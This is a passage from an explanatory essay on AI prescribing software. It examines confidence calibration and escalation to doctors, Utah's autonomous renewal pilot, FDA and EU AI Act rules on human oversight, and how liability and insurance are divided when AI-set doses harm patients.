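The safeguard works only if the software's confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the software is right. If the software assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 prescriptions, about 90 of them should be correct.

Suppose software handles 1,000 renewals. It is 99% confident about each of 800 and 80% confident about each of the other 200, and it sends anything below 95% to a doctor. If it is calibrated, 8 of the 800 and 40 of the 200 are wrong. Doctors review the 200 and have a chance to catch 40 of the 48 errors.

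Now suppose the software is overconfident, and the renewals it rates at 99% are right only 95% of the time. Doctors still review the same 200 cases, but 40 errors go out unreviewed instead of 8, and nothing on the screen would show the difference. LaRocco and colleagues cite research showing that large language models tend to be overconfident.

Software can be perfectly calibrated and still give a doctor no help in choosing which cases to check. This happens if it gives every renewal a confidence of 95% and is right 95% of the time. An average can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. If the software is right for 97% of 900 ordinary patients and 77% of 100 patients with kidney disease, it is right for 95% overall, but nearly a quarter of the kidney patients get a wrong prescription.

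Respondents rated the safety of two agents on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never escalates. The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. On average, they considered escalation based on unreliable confidence less safe than no escalation, perhaps because it would make everyone assume the remaining cases were safe. But the survey labelled the agents "Calibrated" and "Uncalibrated" without explaining what calibration meant, so some respondents may have reacted only to the labels.

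Only 5.3% of respondents wanted the AI company to set the threshold. Most chose some kind of regulator, independent clinical board or group of stakeholders, but no single option won a majority.

### Two reasons to be unsure

Software can have low confidence because several treatments are reasonable and the evidence doesn't favour one, as when a patient with high blood pressure could equally well start either of two drugs. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data won't remove it.

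The software may instead be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar patients, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A model trained mostly on middle-aged adults might be uncertain about the dose for a teenager who has had a kidney transplant. The right dose may be obvious to a transplant specialist, and more data could help the model.

The survey described one case of each kind without using the technical terms. About 60% of respondents said the two needed fundamentally different approaches. Their preferences for what the screen should show also differed:

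| What the screen should show | Good options compete | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The options, with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues want software to hide its recommendation when a patient is unlike its training data, because the recommendation has no sound basis and could still influence the doctor. The sepsis simulation supports this concern, since some doctors moved towards unsafe doses they could have rejected. But fewer than half of respondents wanted the recommendation hidden, and some asked for both the data and the options. A doctor who has never treated such a patient may want any guidance available.

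The distinction may also be hard to make in practice. A patient with failing kidneys might have two reasonable treatments, and similar patients might also be rare in the training data. The software then has to detect that it has too little data on such patients, which an overconfident model does badly.

### How much autonomy would be left

LaRocco and colleagues want calibrated escalation, screens that distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and a record of the reasoning behind each decision. They argue that software with all three safeguards "resembles a heavily supervised decision-support tool more than an autonomous agent".

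Whether that is true depends mostly on how many cases the software escalates. In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI escalated 28% of cases. At that rate, 720 of every 1,000 prescriptions would still go out without a doctor's prior approval once the pilot reached its later phases. The other two safeguards wouldn't change this number, because different screens help only in cases that reach a clinician, and a record of the reasoning helps investigators after the patient has the drug.

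The claim is more convincing if the threshold is strict. Doctors in Utah wanted more information in about 65 of the 720 cases that the AI would have renewed. A threshold that caught most of those would probably catch many sound renewals too. If it sent 900 of every 1,000 cases to doctors, the AI would have little autonomy but would also save little time.

An insulin pump that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so escalating 28% of them would mean about 81 calls to a clinician, which would make the pump unusable. Pumps instead rely on caps and frequent new readings, and they did well in trials. Calling per-decision confidence a minimum condition for all autonomous dosing is therefore too strong.

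The paper considers a similar objection, that it might be enough to set narrow limits on what software may do and audit it afterwards, as with self-driving cars. It argues that once software has authority to prescribe, there must be a way to determine when it should act and for others to examine each decision. This argument is stronger when applied to an agent that handles nearly 200 drugs than to a pump that delivers one.

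### A bill to let AI prescribe

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI count as a "practitioner" that can prescribe drugs under federal law. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it in January 2025. According to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, the state would have to authorise the AI to prescribe, and the FDA would have to have approved, cleared or authorised it.

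The FDA condition may require less evidence than it seems to, because one accepted route is 510(k) clearance, which UpDoc's insulin software obtained without a new clinical trial. The bill also doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a doctor would have to review the prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). FDA or a state could add such limits.

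The bill is far from becoming law. The latest action listed by Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, is its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Schweikert introduced it. The bill had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*. Schweikert's similar 2023 bill never left committee. This one will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

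### When dosing software counts as a medical device

FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate the practice of medicine. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The software must meet all four conditions:

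1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a clinician's decision instead of replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives only one treatment option normally fails the third condition. In January 2026, FDA said it would not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer position within the same approach.

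The change probably won't free much dosing software from regulation. Software that recommends 12 units of insulin to a ward doctor gives a single answer, but 11 or 13 units may be just as reasonable, so it is hard to claim that only one option is appropriate. If the software uses a continuous glucose monitor, it fails the first condition. Sepsis advice fails the fourth if the decision is urgent, because FDA (2026) doubts that a clinician would have time to review the advice. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, and FDA's examples include a calculator that helps people with diabetes choose their mealtime insulin dose.

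FDA cites automation bias to explain why urgent advice needs regulation. But for less urgent advice, the fourth condition depends on what the developer intends and what it discloses, such as the software's inputs, training data and test results. Only some developers may need to test whether people can use this information. A product with good explanations could therefore escape regulation even if doctors accepted almost every recommendation without reading the explanations.

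### Why a state waiver may not be enough

Utah's pilot relies on the state's power to waive its own laws. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that such a waiver doesn't make the pilot legal under federal law. *Paper*, a University of Illinois news release about their article, explains two possible problems.

The first is that Doctronic's software may be a medical device. If so, FDA would normally have to authorise it before anyone used it, even in a pilot, and it doesn't appear to have had this review. FDA's guidance supports Gerke on this point, because the software deals directly with patients.

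The second problem is who authorises the renewal. Federal law requires a prescriber, defined as a "practitioner licensed by law", to do it. Gerke thinks the plain meaning is a licensed human, but Public Citizen, a consumer group, says it remains unclear whether a practitioner can be nonhuman and that Congress or the courts may have to decide. A drug sold without a valid prescription is legally "misbranded", and selling it can be a crime.

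States mostly decide which people may prescribe, and Utah could say so in reply, but waiving the licence requirement for an AI isn't the same as licensing it. According to its full title, H.R. 238 would "clarify" that AI can qualify to prescribe, which implies that the law may already allow it. Gerke, however, describes the bill as changing the law.

This second problem matters less while a doctor approves every renewal, because a licensed person then authorises the drug, but it becomes serious in the later phases. The FDA has so far taken no enforcement action, and Gerke expects the agency to decide in practice whether autonomous renewal continues. She and her co-authors accept that such renewal may help "in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

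### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the AI, such as hospitals, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Dosing software will generally count as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

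These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Even then, the Act won't require a person to approve every dose. An insulin pump could comply if its user can understand the alarms and stop the device. But if a hospital gave a doctor the authority to override prescriptions and too little time to read them, it would be hard to argue that the oversight was effective.

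### How a doctor can be blamed for an unchecked dose

LaRocco and colleagues gave respondents four scenarios in which an AI prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI acted without informing a clinician. In the other two, it escalated the case and reported its confidence, and the clinician agreed and wrote down why. Respondents scored each party's responsibility from 0 to 5.

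In all four scenarios, the AI company, the regulator and the health system had a higher average responsibility score than the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had escalated with low confidence. But the patient always scored lowest, which pulled down the average for individuals. For example, if the clinician scored 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 2.5, the individuals would average 2, less than the organisations, even though the clinician scored highest. Something like this may have happened, because a caption in the paper says organisations got more responsibility except when the AI escalated.

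The AI's confidence made little difference. When the AI acted alone, the company's score was 0.29 points higher if the AI had been very confident. When a clinician reviewed the case, the clinician's score was 0.16 points higher if the AI had been unsure. The clinician in the survey had a real chance to review the case, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test cases with too little time to do so.

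The time a doctor had to review a dose could matter a great deal in court. Suppose a doctor has 30 minutes to approve 60 AI prescriptions, one of which doesn't account for a patient's failing kidneys. Looking up kidney results takes two minutes per patient, or two hours for all 60. The doctor approves every prescription and the patient is harmed, but the record shows only the approval, not how many prescriptions were in the queue.

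The patient's lawyer can argue that a careful doctor would have looked up the result. The doctor can reply that nobody could have checked every patient, but the hospital may say the doctor should have asked for more time. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*) that in most US states the healthcare provider remains liable when an AI tool contributes to harm.

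Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends clinicians in legal claims, warns that a doctor could face a negligence claim for rejecting the software's good advice as well as for following its bad advice. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the organisation calls doctors in this position a "liability sink". In England and Wales, patients may also find it harder to claim against the developer. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defects without proof of negligence. The Law Commission plans to review this area of law.

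A doctor's name may appear on a prescription even if no doctor saw it. According to HealthDay, Nolla Health's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the company's acne prescriptions in Utah will carry a clinician's name although no person writes them. An injured patient would then have an obvious person to sue, though the name doesn't settle who is liable.

LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by the kind of uncertainty. If there were several good options and a clinician chose one, the clinician would usually answer for the result. If the patient was unlike the training data and the software acted anyway, the developer would. This is fairer than always blaming the clinician, but the developer's software would decide which kind of uncertainty applied. A company could reduce its liability by classifying unfamiliar patients as cases with several good options, so someone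 independent would need to check the classifications.

### What developers and insurers have accepted

Developers have accepted some responsibility, but not much is settled. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. He sees this as a sign that more technology companies may accept part of the risk. He describes a current "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control and answer for AI agents. Utah's AI office says that companies in its programme remain responsible for their actions, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, but that position doesn't establish how a court would divide a claim between a company and a doctor.

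The American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent a tool's risks. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. Such laws would need to preserve patients' claims against the developer or hospital, or an injured patient could be left with nobody to compensate them.

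Some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes standard forms published in January 2026 that let insurers exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In its professional liability policies, which cover malpractice, Hamilton Select excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. This exclusion might apply to an insulin product like UpDoc's, in which a language model talks to the patient, even if a fixed algorithm miscalculated the dose. Another insurer, Berkley, has an exclusion that applies to any use of AI by anyone.

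Even policies without these exclusions may leave some errors uncovered. If a doctor reads an AI-generated note and misses an error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, which the doctor's insurance should cover. If the same error goes into a prescription unread, the insurer could argue that no professional made a mistake. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to keep requiring a clinician's approval, even if the clinician has no time to check the dose.
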